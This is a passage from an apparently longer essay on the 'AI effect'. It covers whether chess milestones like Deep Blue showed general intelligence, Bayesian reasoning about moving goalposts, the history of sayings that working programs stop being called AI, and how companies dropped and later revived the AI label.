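Other people still found the premise tempting. *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, an essay on the contest between Kasparov and Deep Blue, remarks how surprising it would be if a machine could beat the greatest player in history and yet be "fundamentally stupid", but presents this thought as a temptation that IBM and Bill Gates were resisting. According to *The Chess Master and the Computer* in The New York Review of Books, AI researchers enjoyed the victory but were dismayed that Deep Blue was nothing like the humanlike player their predecessors had imagined.

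### Language and vision as the harder cases

By the 1990s, AI researchers were claiming that success at other tasks would be enough to show general intelligence. In 1991, the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, had an entry for "AI-complete" problems, which it defined as those that presuppose general AI and called "just too hard". The entry, quoted in Yampolskiy's *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, gives two examples: seeing as well as a person does, and understanding and speaking a language as well as a person does. A 1992 encyclopedia of AI also listed vision and language, along with problem solving and reasoning from stored knowledge. *AI-complete* (1995), an entry in the online computing dictionary FOLDOC, repeats the Jargon File's definition.

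Neither list includes chess or dictation. Driving is less clear, because a driver has to see but does not need all of a person's visual abilities. Anyone in the 1990s who said that success at a task would amount to general AI was more likely to mean conversation than chess.

Yampolskiy tries to define the slang term "AI-complete" mathematically by borrowing from the theory of NP-completeness, which classifies problems by how hard they are for computers. He starts with the set of all problems that at least one human mind can solve. A problem in this set is AI-complete if an efficient procedure can translate every other problem in the set into it. Anyone who could solve an AI-complete problem could then solve all the others by translating them into it.

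Conversation meets the definition because a judge in a Turing test can ask about anything, so any problem that a person can solve can be put to the machine as a question. Chess doesn't meet it, because a chessboard can hold only a small amount of information. Nobody could set up the pieces so that the best move answers a question about a poem. This reason for denying that chess needs general intelligence doesn't depend on knowing how Deep Blue worked.

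The definition is less useful for judging actual products, because it applies only to whole, unrestricted tasks. Yampolskiy argues that understanding speech is AI-complete, since software can read any written question aloud, but a dictation program only has to write down the words. The 1992 encyclopedia has a similar weakness, as it calls vision AI-complete provided that "interpreting" an image is defined broadly enough. This makes the claim almost true by definition, but then no camera system a company might sell would count as having solved vision.

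### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Chollet's main objection is to judging machines by what chess skill shows about people. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, using abilities that could also have been used to learn many other things, so strong play is good evidence of general intelligence in a person. Deep Blue's programmers did most of this learning for it. Hernández-Orallo (2016) even suggests in *AI Evaluation* that the research team defeated Kasparov with the help of a powerful computer.

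Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Over a given range of tasks, a more intelligent system needs less built-in knowledge and less experience to become good at new tasks, allowing for how different they are from those it has met before. Skill at one task can't measure this efficiency, because developers can produce that skill by building in what they know about the task, as Deep Blue's designers did, or by supplying an enormous amount of training data.

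His extreme case of the second method is a table that lists situations in a video game with the right action for each. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar one in the table and takes the action listed for it. If the developers can generate unlimited data, they can fill in the table until the program plays superbly, but they will have learned nothing about how to make a machine adapt, and the program will be useless at any other game.

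OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 is an example of this. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but it had learned only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found strategies within days that beat it reliably. A person who could beat the best players would not usually be so easy for weaker players to beat.

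On this view, many people who complain about the AI effect confuse the programmers' intelligence with the program's. The programmers showed intelligence when they worked out how to make a machine play chess, and the program is the product of that work. Chollet concludes that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is itself to learn a broad range of new tasks. He designed ARC, a set of puzzles, to test for that.

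But general AI usually refers to what a machine can do, not how efficiently it learned to do it. If developers could use enough training data or built-in knowledge to give a machine skill at most intellectual tasks, they would have built general AI, even if it scored low on Chollet's measure of intelligence. In 2019 he thought this impractical, because the deep learning systems of the time needed examples of nearly every kind of situation they would face. He allowed that later methods derived from deep learning might generalise better. Language models now do a wide range of work, which suggests either that these methods do generalise better or that his 2019 view underestimated how much skill could be gained without better generalisation. His definition of intelligence is a good way to tell these explanations apart, because it measures how efficiently a system learns new skills.

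### First steps

A defender of the argument can concede that a chess machine isn't intelligent and still call it a first step towards intelligence. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel named this reasoning the first-step fallacy. Dreyfus (2012), in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, explains that people who use it already assume that the last step will succeed. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared early claims of progress in AI to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

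*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) treats the assumption that success on a narrow task is a first step towards general AI as the first of four common fallacies. It gives Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as examples of systems that people hailed as first steps. Mitchell and Dreyfus both think that the usual obstacle to further progress is common sense. Dreyfus's example in the 1960s was betting on a horse race. A horse's age, jockey and past results are normally enough to go on, but sometimes it matters that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner, and nobody can list all such facts for a program in advance.

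The fallacy is real, but pointing it out doesn't settle whether a particular success is a step towards general intelligence. People who said Deep Blue was one were wrong, but those who said it of GPT-3 seem to have been right, whatever their reasons, since GPT-3 was an early member of the family of models that now write software and prove theorems. In 2012 Dreyfus wrote that there was no reason to think anyone was making progress towards AI. The fallacy doesn't justify that claim, because an unsound argument for progress is not evidence that there has been none.

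### Moravec's paradox

People tend to pick milestones that are hard for people. Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to give a computer an adult's performance at checkers or intelligence tests, and "difficult or impossible" to give it a one-year-old's skills at perceiving and moving. This observation became known as Moravec's paradox. Moravec attributed this to evolution, while Marvin Minsky's explanation was that "we're least aware of what our minds do best".

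If they are right, people are poor judges of which tasks need the most intelligence, because they judge by how much effort a task takes them. Mitchell finds the same mistake in more recent claims. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng suggested that AI could probably soon automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second, although people can do a lot of unconscious work in a second. DeepMind's researchers called Go one of the most challenging domains. The psychologist Gary Marcus answered that charades is much harder for a machine, because a player has to act, use language and guess what other people are thinking.

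Robots still provide good evidence for the paradox. For *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff* (2026), Quanta Magazine asked researchers behind two leading humanoid robots, Boston Dynamics' Atlas and Agility's Digit, whether their machines could handle any set of stairs or doorway. One answered "Not reliably" and the other didn't think the problem was "totally solved". *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) takes its figure from Stanford's AI Index, an annual report on the field.

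Language is evidence against Moravec's paradox. In 2021, Mitchell listed walking down a crowded pavement, making sense of a scene and carrying on a conversation among the easy things that had turned out to be hardest for machines. Machines now converse well but still walk unreliably, so the paradox fits physical skills much better than everything people do without effort.

Moravec's paradox may never have been more than a loose generalisation. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Narayanan points out that it would be useful if true, because anyone could predict what AI would do next from how hard each task is for people. But Narayanan argues that nobody has tested it and that it predicts less than its popularity suggests. One problem is that people remember the surprising cases. Recognising a printed digit is easy for both people and computers, and predicting next year's share prices is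 hard for both, but nobody quotes these as evidence against the paradox.

If a task's difficulty for people is only a rough guide to its difficulty for machines, the case for chess as a milestone is weaker. The prestige of grandmasters is then weak evidence of how close a champion chess program is to general AI.

### When a narrow success is informative

A narrow success can be evidence about general AI if the two have a common cause. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, expected the kind of computing power behind Deep Blue to drive sensors, wheels and grippers as well. He thought computers might then seem alive before they seemed intelligent, like "a weird kind of animal" that happened to be good at chess. In this account, greater computing power advances both chess and robotics, so progress in one is a reason to expect progress in the other, even though chess itself contributes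 nothing to robotics.

A milestone provides less new evidence when people could already have predicted it. In 1997, anyone could look up how quickly computers were getting faster, and Kurzweil had used that trend to forecast a computer chess champion. For people who already believed the trend would continue, Deep Blue's victory added little evidence. AlphaGo's victory was more informative because people could not look up in advance whether a neural network would learn to judge Go positions. Other programmers could also apply AlphaGo's method to other problems.

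One useful test of any milestone is how much of the work would have to be redone for the next task. Deep Blue's developers would have had to redo nearly everything except the general techniques of search and parallel computing. With a language model that has learned to write software, very little may have to be redone.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers makes the argument from a milestone clearer. Suppose that general AI has a 2% chance of arriving this decade, and that it will master chess if it arrives. If chess needs general intelligence, no narrow program can become champion. If it doesn't, a narrow program has a 30% chance of becoming champion this decade, assuming general AI hasn't arrived.

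Two people accept all of this but differ on the second premise. One is 50% sure that a machine needs general intelligence to win at chess, and the other is 95% sure. Then both learn that a machine has become champion, but learn nothing else about it.

| | 50% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| General AI arrives and becomes champion | 2% | 2% |
| A narrow program becomes champion | 98% × 50% × 30% = 14.7% | 98% × 5% × 30% = 1.47% |
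| Some machine becomes champion | 16.7% | 3.47% |
| Chance that the champion is general | 2 ÷ 16.7 = 12% | 2 ÷ 3.47 = 58% |

The first person should think the champion is probably narrow. The second, who was so sure about chess, should think it is more likely than not to be general. The invented figures show that the same news can justify excitement in one person and indifference in another without either being biased.

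The news should also make both people less confident in the second premise, that chess needs general intelligence, even before anyone has examined the machine. This is because a champion is much more likely if the premise is false (about 31%) than if it is true (2%). For the first person, who gave the premise a 50% chance, the probability that it is true and a champion appears was 1% (50% of 2%), while the total probability of a champion was 16.7%. Their confidence in the premise should therefore drop from 50% to 6% (1% divided by 16.7%). The same calculation lowers the second person's confidence from 95% to 55%.

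Then somebody asks the champion what checkmate is, and it can't answer. It turns out to do nothing except play chess. Both people now see no chance that it has general intelligence. The second premise is therefore false, since a machine without general intelligence has become champion. This doesn't affect the first premise, and people may still need general intelligence to play chess well.

The second person went from 2% to 58% and then to zero, and each change was the right response to the evidence. But someone who heard only the last part, "It's just a chess program, and chess never needed intelligence", could easily accuse this person of moving the goalposts.

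### A test for bias

Some people who say the same thing are biased, and probability theory offers a way to catch them. Let H be the belief in question, such as "machines will become generally intelligent by 2050", and let E be a possible piece of evidence, such as "a computer becomes chess champion by 2000". Then

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E).

P(H) is the probability someone gives to H now. P(H | E) and P(H | not E) are the probabilities they should give it if E happens and if it doesn't. P(H) has to equal the average of the other two, weighted by how likely each outcome is. In the worked example, the first person has a 16.7% chance of moving to 12% and an 83.3% chance of moving to zero, because no champion would mean no general AI. The weighted average is 2%, the same as the person's starting probability.

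If failure would lower a belief, success must raise it. Suppose a doubter in 1990 gives H a 20% chance and thinks a computer has a 50% chance of winning the title by 2000. If a failure would lower their belief in H to 15%, a victory must raise it to 25%. The rise can be much smaller if they expected the victory. If they gave a computer a 90% chance of winning, the same fall to 15% would be balanced by a rise to only about 20.6%. So someone who expected Deep Blue to win could reasonably change their belief very little when it did, but a loss should have lowered it.

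Yudkowsky illustrates the rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. Both a wicked life and a good one counted as proof of guilt, since witches were said to pretend to be virtuous. Both fear and calm in prison counted as proof too. Spee noticed the pattern because he had dealt with many of the accused, whereas someone following a single case would have heard only one of the two opposite arguments.

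Bias among critics of AI is hard to show because conflicting claims may come from different people. One critic may say in 1970 that computers can't think because they play chess badly, and another may say in 1997 that chess has nothing to do with thinking, without either being inconsistent. Evidence of bias would be a single critic who counted failure at a task against machines and then refused to count success at it in their favour.

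Such a person could reply that the machine succeeded by a narrow method, which revealed that the task was never a good test. The worked example shows that this reply can be correct. But if chess doesn't need general intelligence, then the bad chess of earlier computers was never evidence that they lacked it. Someone who is honestly correcting a mistake about chess has to withdraw that old argument too, and should be less confident the next time they feel sure that a task needs general intelligence.

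Hofstadter does fairly well by this standard. He had put his view of chess in print, and he openly said he had been wrong while the human champion was still winning. He was less cautious about music and literature. In 1996 he held that they needed deep emotional qualities that computers didn't have, apparently with much the same confidence he had once had about chess. But he also said he would feel it was a terrible thing if a computer produced either "at an artistic level", so he wasn't planning to dismiss such an achievement.

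Davis's argument is weaker on one point. He wrote that Kasparov's victory in 1996 proved Hofstadter right about the power of abstraction, because Kasparov had stepped back from the game, found the machine's weaknesses and exploited them. He added that the point would stand even if a later program won. He may have had other good reasons to value abstraction, but in that case the match was hardly proof of its power. He could not count Kasparov's win as evidence for the idea without also counting his loss the following year as evidence against it.

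In 1965 Dreyfus treated slow progress in games, translation and pattern recognition as a sign that AI was approaching a limit, so later successes in all three should have raised his opinion of AI's prospects. Nothing in his 2012 article suggests that they did. He had made a partial exception for chess, though, because a machine could in principle calculate its way through any game with a finite number of positions.

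The philosopher John Searle, quoted in the same 1996 newspaper article as Hofstadter, called Deep Blue "a hunk of junk" and gave two reasons. The first was that chess is mathematically trivial, unlike football or war, so a machine could still impress him at something else. The second was that intelligence requires consciousness, and a computer doesn't worry about its next move. On that second view, no performance can count as evidence of machine intelligence. Searle can hold this view without bias as long as he never counts a machine's failures as evidence against its intelligence either.

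### Knowing how the machine works

In a 1948 report, before any computer could play chess well, Alan Turing gave a different reason for discounting. He wrote that whether people regard something as intelligent depends as much on their own state of mind and training as on the thing itself (quoted in Gonçalves, 2025, *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*). If we can explain and predict its behaviour, "we have little temptation to imagine intelligence". One person might therefore consider an object intelligent while a second does not, because the second "would have found out the rules of its behaviour".

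Gonçalves connects this with the AI effect, which he calls the counterpart of the ELIZA effect. In the ELIZA effect, people who don't know how a program works overestimate its intelligence, while in the AI effect, people who do know may underestimate it. He thinks this is one reason Turing wanted the judges in his test to be ordinary people rather than experts on machines.

In Kasparov's first game against Deep Blue in 1996, for example, the computer offered a pawn, and Kasparov could see no forced way for it to win the pawn back. In Kasparov (1996), *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, he called this "a wonderful and extremely human move" and his first glimpse of artificial intelligence. He had only the move to judge by, while an IBM engineer could have looked up the calculation that produced it.

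Whether the engineer has better grounds than Kasparov depends on what the engineer concludes. McDermott was scathing about critics who denied Deep Blue any intelligence because it searched "blindly". He argued that any real explanation of intelligence has to describe it in terms of smaller parts that aren't intelligent. Neurons are as blind as chips, so if finding the mechanism were enough to rule out intelligence, a complete theory of the brain would prove that people aren't intelligent.

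He gives the example of a grandmaster who plays well by comparing the position with 10,000 others studied in the past. People call this insight because the right comparison just comes to mind. A computer doing the same would have to check the positions one by one in plain view, and people would call it a trick. Grandmasters can't settle the matter by introspection, because they are unaware of most of what their brains do.

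McDermott still concluded that Deep Blue was not intelligent, or only "a little bit", because it was so narrow. It couldn't recognise a chess piece, pick one up or talk about the game it had just won. This objection would hold whether or not anyone knew how the machine worked, and whether or not it had won. A year earlier, he had told his students that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players, and he admitted that he had been wrong. Like Hofstadter, he compared the machine to something that flies without flapping its wings, but he drew the opposite conclusion, that Deep Blue really did think about chess, just as an aeroplane really does fly.

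How a program works is useful evidence of how far its ability extends. If it searches legal moves, we can predict that it won't hold a conversation, and if it copies actions from a table, we can predict that it will fail in unfamiliar situations. A test could prove either prediction wrong. "It's only calculation" is a good reason for doubt when it leads to a prediction like these, but not when the speaker would say it whatever the machine did.

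This kind of evidence is harder to get for modern neural networks. Mitchell describes their decision-making as often opaque, and even their developers can explain only part of what they do. By Turing's account, people should therefore be more tempted to see intelligence in them than they were in Deep Blue. That temptation is no better evidence about intelligence than an engineer's lack of it, because a network that is hard to explain can still have learned a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar cases.

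## How working programs stopped being called AI

Turing observed that people stop seeing intelligence once they find out the rules. By September 1982, people were making the same point as a joke: if you can understand how it works, it isn't AI. *As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore* (O'Toole, 2024) dates fifteen versions of this and similar sayings. The table gives the main ones, some reworded.

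| Date | Saying | Who said it |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | AI is the name for problems we can't yet solve properly by computer | Bertram Raphael, according to Donald Michie |
| 1979 | Whenever a computer managed something, critics said it wasn't thinking | Pamela McCorduck |
| 1979 | AI is whatever hasn't been done yet | Larry Tesler, according to Douglas Hofstadter |
| May 1982 | If it's useful, it isn't AI | Anonymous |
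| September 1982 | If you can understand how it works, it isn't AI | Anonymous |
| May 1983 | If you know what you're doing, or find out, it isn't AI any more | Beau Sheil |
| 1984 | If it works, it isn't AI | Anonymous; credited to Edward Feigenbaum in 1988 |
| April 1985 | An AI idea that becomes a useful system is, in some sense, no longer AI | Roger Schank and Larry Hunter |
| October 2011 | As soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more | John McCarthy, according to Bertrand Meyer |

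Nick Bostrom, Melanie Mitchell and Mustafa Suleyman all credit the last saying to McCarthy in their books, citing the same 2012 article by Moshe Vardi. The earliest attribution O'Toole found is from October 2011, after McCarthy's death. McCarthy may well have said it, since similar jokes had circulated for almost thirty years, but the attribution isn't evidence of what he thought in the 1990s.

Tesler, a computer scientist, disputed Hofstadter's wording of his saying. In *CV*, he recalled decades later that he had actually said, in about 1970, "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The difference matters because Hofstadter's version is about which problems belong to a field of research, while Tesler's is about people. He explained that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so whatever a machine or an animal can do has to be something other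 than intelligence.

In Raphael's version, programs can stop being called AI without a motive like that. O'Toole gives the example of programs that factorise polynomials, differentiate and integrate. These began as AI, and researchers made such good progress that the work became part of the study of algorithms, without anyone having to think less of calculus.

Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook defined AI as the study of making computers do things that people, for the moment, do better. Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* quotes the definition but mistakenly prints "machines" instead of "people". Under Rich's definition, chess stopped being an AI problem once computers played it better than people, regardless of what anyone thought of Deep Blue.

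Twelve of the fifteen sayings date from 1985 or earlier. Investors were still funding AI then, and no computer had beaten a grandmaster in a serious tournament game, so neither the AI winter nor the milestones of the 1990s could have started the habit.

### "Where's the AI?"

By 1991 Roger Schank was running an institute at Northwestern University that built educational software. Some of the people who saw its programs kept asking him, "Where's the AI?" In his paper of the same name, Schank (1991) identified four ideas they might have in mind.

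Some expected a magic bullet, a technique that would make a machine intelligent without anyone supplying it with knowledge. Others looked for an inference engine, the part of an expert system that applies the rules. Others held what Schank called the "gee whiz" view, which counted anything no machine had done before as AI. Schank himself thought real AI has to learn from experience, and he admitted that nobody had yet produced any by this definition.

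The "gee whiz" view leads to the AI effect, because a machine can do something for the first time only once. Schank's examples were chess programs and optical character readers, which turn printed text into computer text. Most people had once considered them AI but no longer did, and Schank's explanation was "that they worked."

He gave three reasons why success had this result. First, the surprise wore off. Second, people confused getting a machine to do something intelligent with building a model of human intelligence, and these programs were clearly not such models. Third, turning a prototype into a reliable product was mostly ordinary software engineering, so even the programmers didn't feel they were doing AI.

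Schank had seen this last problem in his own company, which built ATRANS, a program that read banks' messages about international money transfers. Making it work took about thirty person-years. Programmers who had joined the company to do AI spent their time on endless details, such as the abbreviations of bank names, and they too asked where the AI was. They asked because they could see that very little of their daily work involved a theory of reading, not because they had lost respect for reading itself.

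According to Schank, the real test among researchers was whether a method would "scale up", that is, also solve the larger problem behind the demonstration. When he arrived at Yale in 1974, a colleague had written a program that recognised the spoken numbers one to ten. Schank decided it wasn't AI, because it would have worked by comparing each sound with ten stored patterns, and he couldn't imagine doing that for every English word. By 1991 he could imagine it, but he avoided saying whether the result would be AI.

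Schank applied the same test to chess. Toy shops already sold chess programs, and researchers learned nothing from fast search about how people play or how to solve other kinds of problem. Such programs were therefore "usually deemed not to be AI". He published this six years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

That reason was given in advance, and it is a fairly good one, since a method that works only for chess is weak evidence of progress towards general AI. But Schank's standard excluded a program that beat nearly everybody at chess, while allowing a program to count as AI even if it failed to scale up. He had always thought that SHRDLU, a celebrated language program from 1972, would never work on many more sentences than the 31 it could handle, yet he counted it as AI because it contained "AI ideas", even if they were wrong ones. Only people in the field could say which ideas counted, and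 Schank expected outsiders to find this answer baffling.

### Companies that changed their descriptions

In the early 1980s, companies had the opposite problem, because investors wanted to see some AI in the product. Schank thought the real AI in an expert system was finding out what the expert knew and organising it. But that wouldn't have impressed a venture capitalist, so companies pointed to the inference engine, a fairly simple piece of software that an AI researcher hardly considered AI.

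In *If It Works, It's Not AI*, an MIT thesis based partly on more than twenty interviews, Phillips (1999) reports that AI sales in 1990 were about $400 million, while forecasts made in 1986 had ranged from $2 billion to $12 billion. In the early 1990s most financiers avoided AI companies, and by 1999 the surviving companies described themselves differently.

| Company | What it sold in the 1980s | What it sold by 1999 |
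|---|---|---|
| IntelliCorp | Tools for building expert systems | Business process management and software integration |
| Inference | Tools for building expert systems | Software for online customer service |
| Neuron Data | An expert system tool for personal computers | "Business rules solutions" |
| Carnegie Group | Expert systems for manufacturers | Consulting on customer service and decision support |
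| Artificial Intelligence Corporation | A program that answered questions about databases in English | Tools for writing business rules, as part of Platinum Technology |

Phillips calls the last of these the first AI company. It was founded in 1975 and lost its name in a merger in 1992. When IntelliCorp, then named IntelliGenetics, went public in 1983, a news report said that its programs used "artificial intelligence technology". Expert systems were among AI's best-known products, but a 1988 press release for Neuron Data's expert system tool contrasted it with AI, promising "an open architecture, unlike Lisp artificial intelligence systems". Lisp was the programming language that most AI researchers used, and corporate computer departments disliked it.

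These changes weren't all relabelling. IntelliCorp had bought a different kind of programming tool and deliberately played down its expert systems, so its new description was partly accurate. A better comparison is between XCON, DEC's program for configuring computer orders, and the software of Trilogy, which a group of Stanford students founded in 1990. Trilogy also used rules and other AI techniques to help companies configure their products for customers, and Phillips likens its system to a general-purpose XCON. But XCON was one of the great AI successes of the 1980s, while Trilogy sold its programs as the "Selling Chain" suite.

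Trilogy's choice of name may have had little to do with stigma. Phillips criticises the earlier companies for using sales meetings to discuss the merits of forward and backward chaining, two ways of applying rules, when customers only wanted their problems solved. A sales manager has no particular reason to care whether a program contains AI. William Janeway, an investment banker, made a similar point at a conference in 1983, while the boom was still growing. He thought the parts of AI worth financing might be those that "by definition no longer are Artificial Intelligence".

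The clearest evidence of stigma in the thesis concerns Ascent Technology, which Patrick Winston and three others from MIT's AI laboratory founded in 1986. The company scheduled gates and staff for airlines. Phillips suspects that Winston's position as the laboratory's director made it harder to approach venture capitalists, who were "still scared of the AI concept". This is only a suspicion, and Winston, whom she interviewed about the company, also supervised her thesis. Ascent itself openly listed AI among its technologies on its website, next to databases and data mining. About a third of its revenue came from DARPA, a long-standing sponsor of AI research, so the AI label probably helped in some of its dealings.

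Winston openly used the term "AI" in September 1997, when he chaired a briefing at MIT for senior managers. The first of the "big messages" in *Rethinking Artificial Intelligence*, his summary of the briefing, is "AI is back". Speakers from Microsoft, Netscape, General Electric and Disney discussed what AI was doing for their companies, and Disney's examples included robot animals for *101 Dalmatians*. Winston had a laboratory and a company to promote, but these large firms had less need of the label and were still willing to use it in front of other executives. The briefing took place four months after Deep Blue's victory, which Winston's summary doesn't mention.

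He also recalled that Esther Dyson, who edited an influential industry newsletter, had predicted that AI would become commercially important only when companies embedded it in larger systems, like raisins in raisin bread. Ascent's first gate-scheduling system, for Continental Airlines, fits that description. According to Phillips, it contained a small expert system, and most of the work was connecting everything to the airline's other computers. Customers who bought such a system had little reason to call it AI.

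### What the textbooks counted

The companies and the researchers could disagree about what counted as AI partly because the researchers had never agreed on that themselves. Sweeney tried to find out what researchers counted in practice by classifying the references in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, the leading one of the time. Of the 1,374 scientific works it lists, she set aside 378 that weren't AI research or that she couldn't find, and sorted the other 996 by what the machine in each was supposed to do.

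Sweeney counted a work as "ideal" if the machine aimed at the right or best answer, however it got there, and as "human" if it copied the way people think or behave. The ideal group had 987 works and the human group had 27. All but one of the 27 were also in the ideal group, since people sometimes think and act rationally. The exception was ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, which Sweeney didn't consider rational.

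Russell and Norvig had collected definitions of AI from eight textbooks, and half of these defined it by comparing machines with people. Researchers therefore often defined their subject as the imitation of human intelligence, but almost none of the work in this sample attempted it.

The 99% figure slightly exaggerates the contrast, because the ideal category includes nearly any program designed to get things right, and one textbook's references reflect its authors' interests. But 27 is still a small number for a field that most people expected to build humanlike machines. A researcher could therefore consider a program a success while a member of the public didn't consider it AI at all, without either of them having changed their standard.

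### IBM's answer and the critics'

Deep Blue was AI by the field's own practice. Sweeney puts chess programs in the ideal group because they look for the best move without copying human thought. But IBM said on its web pages for the 1996 and 1997 matches that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence. Richard Korf, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued in 1997 that this was inaccurate.

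IBM's denial is hard to explain as a defence of human pride, the usual motive in popular accounts of the AI effect, because the company had built the machine and was publicising its matches. IBM may have thought the term "AI" would not help its reputation ten years after the collapse of expert systems. Or it may have taken AI to mean imitating human thought, in which case the denial was correct. Sweeney comments that the accuracy of IBM's claim depends on what one means by AI.

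McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", was unimpressed too. In *Science* in 1997, he compared computer chess with what genetics might have become if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing. They would have some science, but mostly very fast flies. In 2023, a reader commenting on Language Log's *The history of "artificial intelligence"* repeated this joke as something that "someone once quipped", without naming McCarthy. People tend to credit him instead with a saying that nobody can trace to his lifetime.

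McCarthy had already compared chess to fruit flies before the match, in a 1990 paper called "Chess as the Drosophila of AI" (*Drosophila* is the fruit fly that geneticists study). He complained that researchers had stopped using chess to study how intelligence works and had started building programs to win tournaments, not that chess needs no intelligence. In his view, a weaker program that chose its moves more as people do could have taught them more than Deep Blue did.

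Several other critics had also stated their views before Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997, so they can't have changed their standards in response to that victory. Schank had excluded brute-force chess from AI in 1991. Hans Moravec had written in 1988 that adult-level play at a board game such as checkers was comparatively easy for a computer. The philosopher John Searle had dismissed Deep Blue in 1996.

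After the machine won, Drew McDermott had to revise his forecast of when computers would challenge the best players. His opinion of the machine seems, if anything, to have risen.

Of these writers, only Hofstadter clearly lowered his opinion of chess because a machine had played it well, in 1996. When he said that chess doesn't require thought, he was openly correcting a belief he had published in 1979, though a reader who knows only the remark might take it for a typical excuse.

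This small group consisted entirely of professionals who had thought about chess computers for years. Someone who first considered the question when Kasparov lost could easily have decided that evening that chess was only calculation. Newspaper quotations can't show how many people did so, because reporters rarely asked the same person before and after the match.

### Stigma, absorption and beliefs about intelligence

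The documents suggest three explanations for the disappearing name, and each predicts something different about when it should disappear and who should drop it.

If commercial stigma was responsible, the name "AI" should have become rarer after the AI winter began, especially among people who needed investors. Much of the evidence from companies fits this. In 1984 McDermott had predicted it, imagining researchers hurriedly renaming their projects after a crash. Neuron Data's press release dates from the year after DARPA gave up its autonomous vehicle and the Lisp market began to collapse. But stigma can't explain why people were already joking in 1982 that nothing useful was AI, when they could still raise millions of dollars by using the name.

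Absorption into other fields and products explains the jokes better. It should happen whenever a technique becomes reliable enough for people outside AI to use, in good times as well as bad. Algorithm specialists took over computer algebra without any scandal. Phillips writes that by the late 1990s AI had become another tool in the programmer's toolbox, and the programmers of ATRANS had lost sight of the AI while they were still building the product. Absorption also explains why the failures were still called AI. Nobody else wanted them, so they stayed in the field and made it look less successful than it was.

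The explanation that people changed their beliefs about what requires intelligence has the least documentary support. If it is right, the same person should call a task a mark of intelligence before a machine can do it and deny this afterwards. Hofstadter did so for chess, and for a defensible reason. The less flattering version, in which people redefine intelligence to reserve it for humans, comes mainly from McCorduck and Tesler, who were describing other people's reactions. They may have been right, since both had heard plenty of reactions, but their complaints about unnamed critics are weaker evidence than a critic's own statements from before and after a machine succeeded.

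Language Log reproduces a Google Books graph of how often "artificial intelligence" appears in books published each year, which helps date the change. One reader put the phrase's peak at around 1986. Another, who had plotted several phrases together, reported that "neural networks" overtook it in about 1990 and peaked in about 1995. The readers estimated these years by eye, so the dates are approximate.

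Use of the phrase had been declining for about ten years by 1997, so Deep Blue can't have caused the decline. Stigma fits these dates fairly well. Researchers may have switched to "neural networks" because the name had a better reputation, but they were also moving to a different technique, and a graph of phrases can't separate the two. It also can't distinguish an author who renamed a program from one who stopped writing about the subject.

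### The return of the name

Neural networks provide a better test, because the name "AI" came back. During the 2010s they became much better at recognising speech and images, and researchers usually described this work as "machine learning" or "deep learning". According to Communications of the ACM, discussion of machine learning in books overtook discussion of AI and even of computer science. The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge wrote that many experts in machine learning would be surprised, and possibly irritated, to hear their work called AI, because to them AI was a long list of failed ideas. By the time his book came out in 2021, this was out of date, because the same kind of work was widely sold as AI.

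Neural networks gained the name AI in the 2010s, when they were working well, which counts against the idea that a technique loses the name because it works. The historian's column in Communications of the ACM remarks that the computer industry normally invents new names to make old ideas sound exciting, but this time gave an old name to new technology. The column's explanation is that "machine learning" sounds technical, while everybody knows artificial intelligence from films. The name also made it easier for the founders of AI companies to persuade people that general AI was close.

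Artzi, in *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI*, similarly describes the name "AI" as coming to machine learning from outside, through funding programmes and publicity, and not because the researchers wanted it. This is close to what happened with inference engines in the early 1980s. In both booms, people with money were looking for AI, and others presented work to them under that name.

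The label "AI" went away when it frightened investors and came back when it attracted them, which is strong evidence for the commercial explanation. It isn't conclusive, because the new systems were also more capable and more general than the old ones, and some people surely called them AI because they thought the name finally fitted. But that possibility also counts against the popular story that people withhold the name from anything machines can do. If that were true, they should have been especially unwilling to apply it to a program that could write an essay.

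Absorption can also explain part of the reversal. An airline bought a scheduling system with some AI in it, whereas someone who opens a chatbot is using the AI model directly. Wooldridge had written that internet chatbots that relied on keywords and canned replies, as ELIZA did, were "not AI". A few years later, most people's first example of AI was a chatbot, though one that worked very differently.

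In *Artificial Intelligence*, an article from January 2026, the linguist Emily Bender argues that people use the term as if it referred to a coherent set of technologies, and that it doesn't. The historian in Communications of the ACM agrees at least that it covered an arbitrary collection of technologies in both centuries. If so, neither the loss of the name in the 1990s nor its return is much evidence of whether a program was intelligent.

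A program can also stop being called AI without anyone deciding that its task was easy or never needed intelligence. The historian notes that when people at his university talk about AI, they almost always mean programs that generate text or images. They have stopped mentioning DeepMind's work on predicting the shapes of proteins, which contributed to a Nobel Prize in 2024, because they are more interested in programs they can talk to.

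## Experiments on how people react to machine achievements

Company statements and press coverage are not good evidence of how ordinary people react to machine achievements, because companies had commercial reasons to avoid the word "AI" and reporters mostly quoted people who already had a view. Psychologists can get better evidence by randomly assigning some people to read about a machine's abilities and others to read about something else, then comparing their responses. The main experiments of this kind date from 2023 or later, so they study reactions to art programs, robots and chatbots rather than Deep Blue.

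### Traits that machines lack

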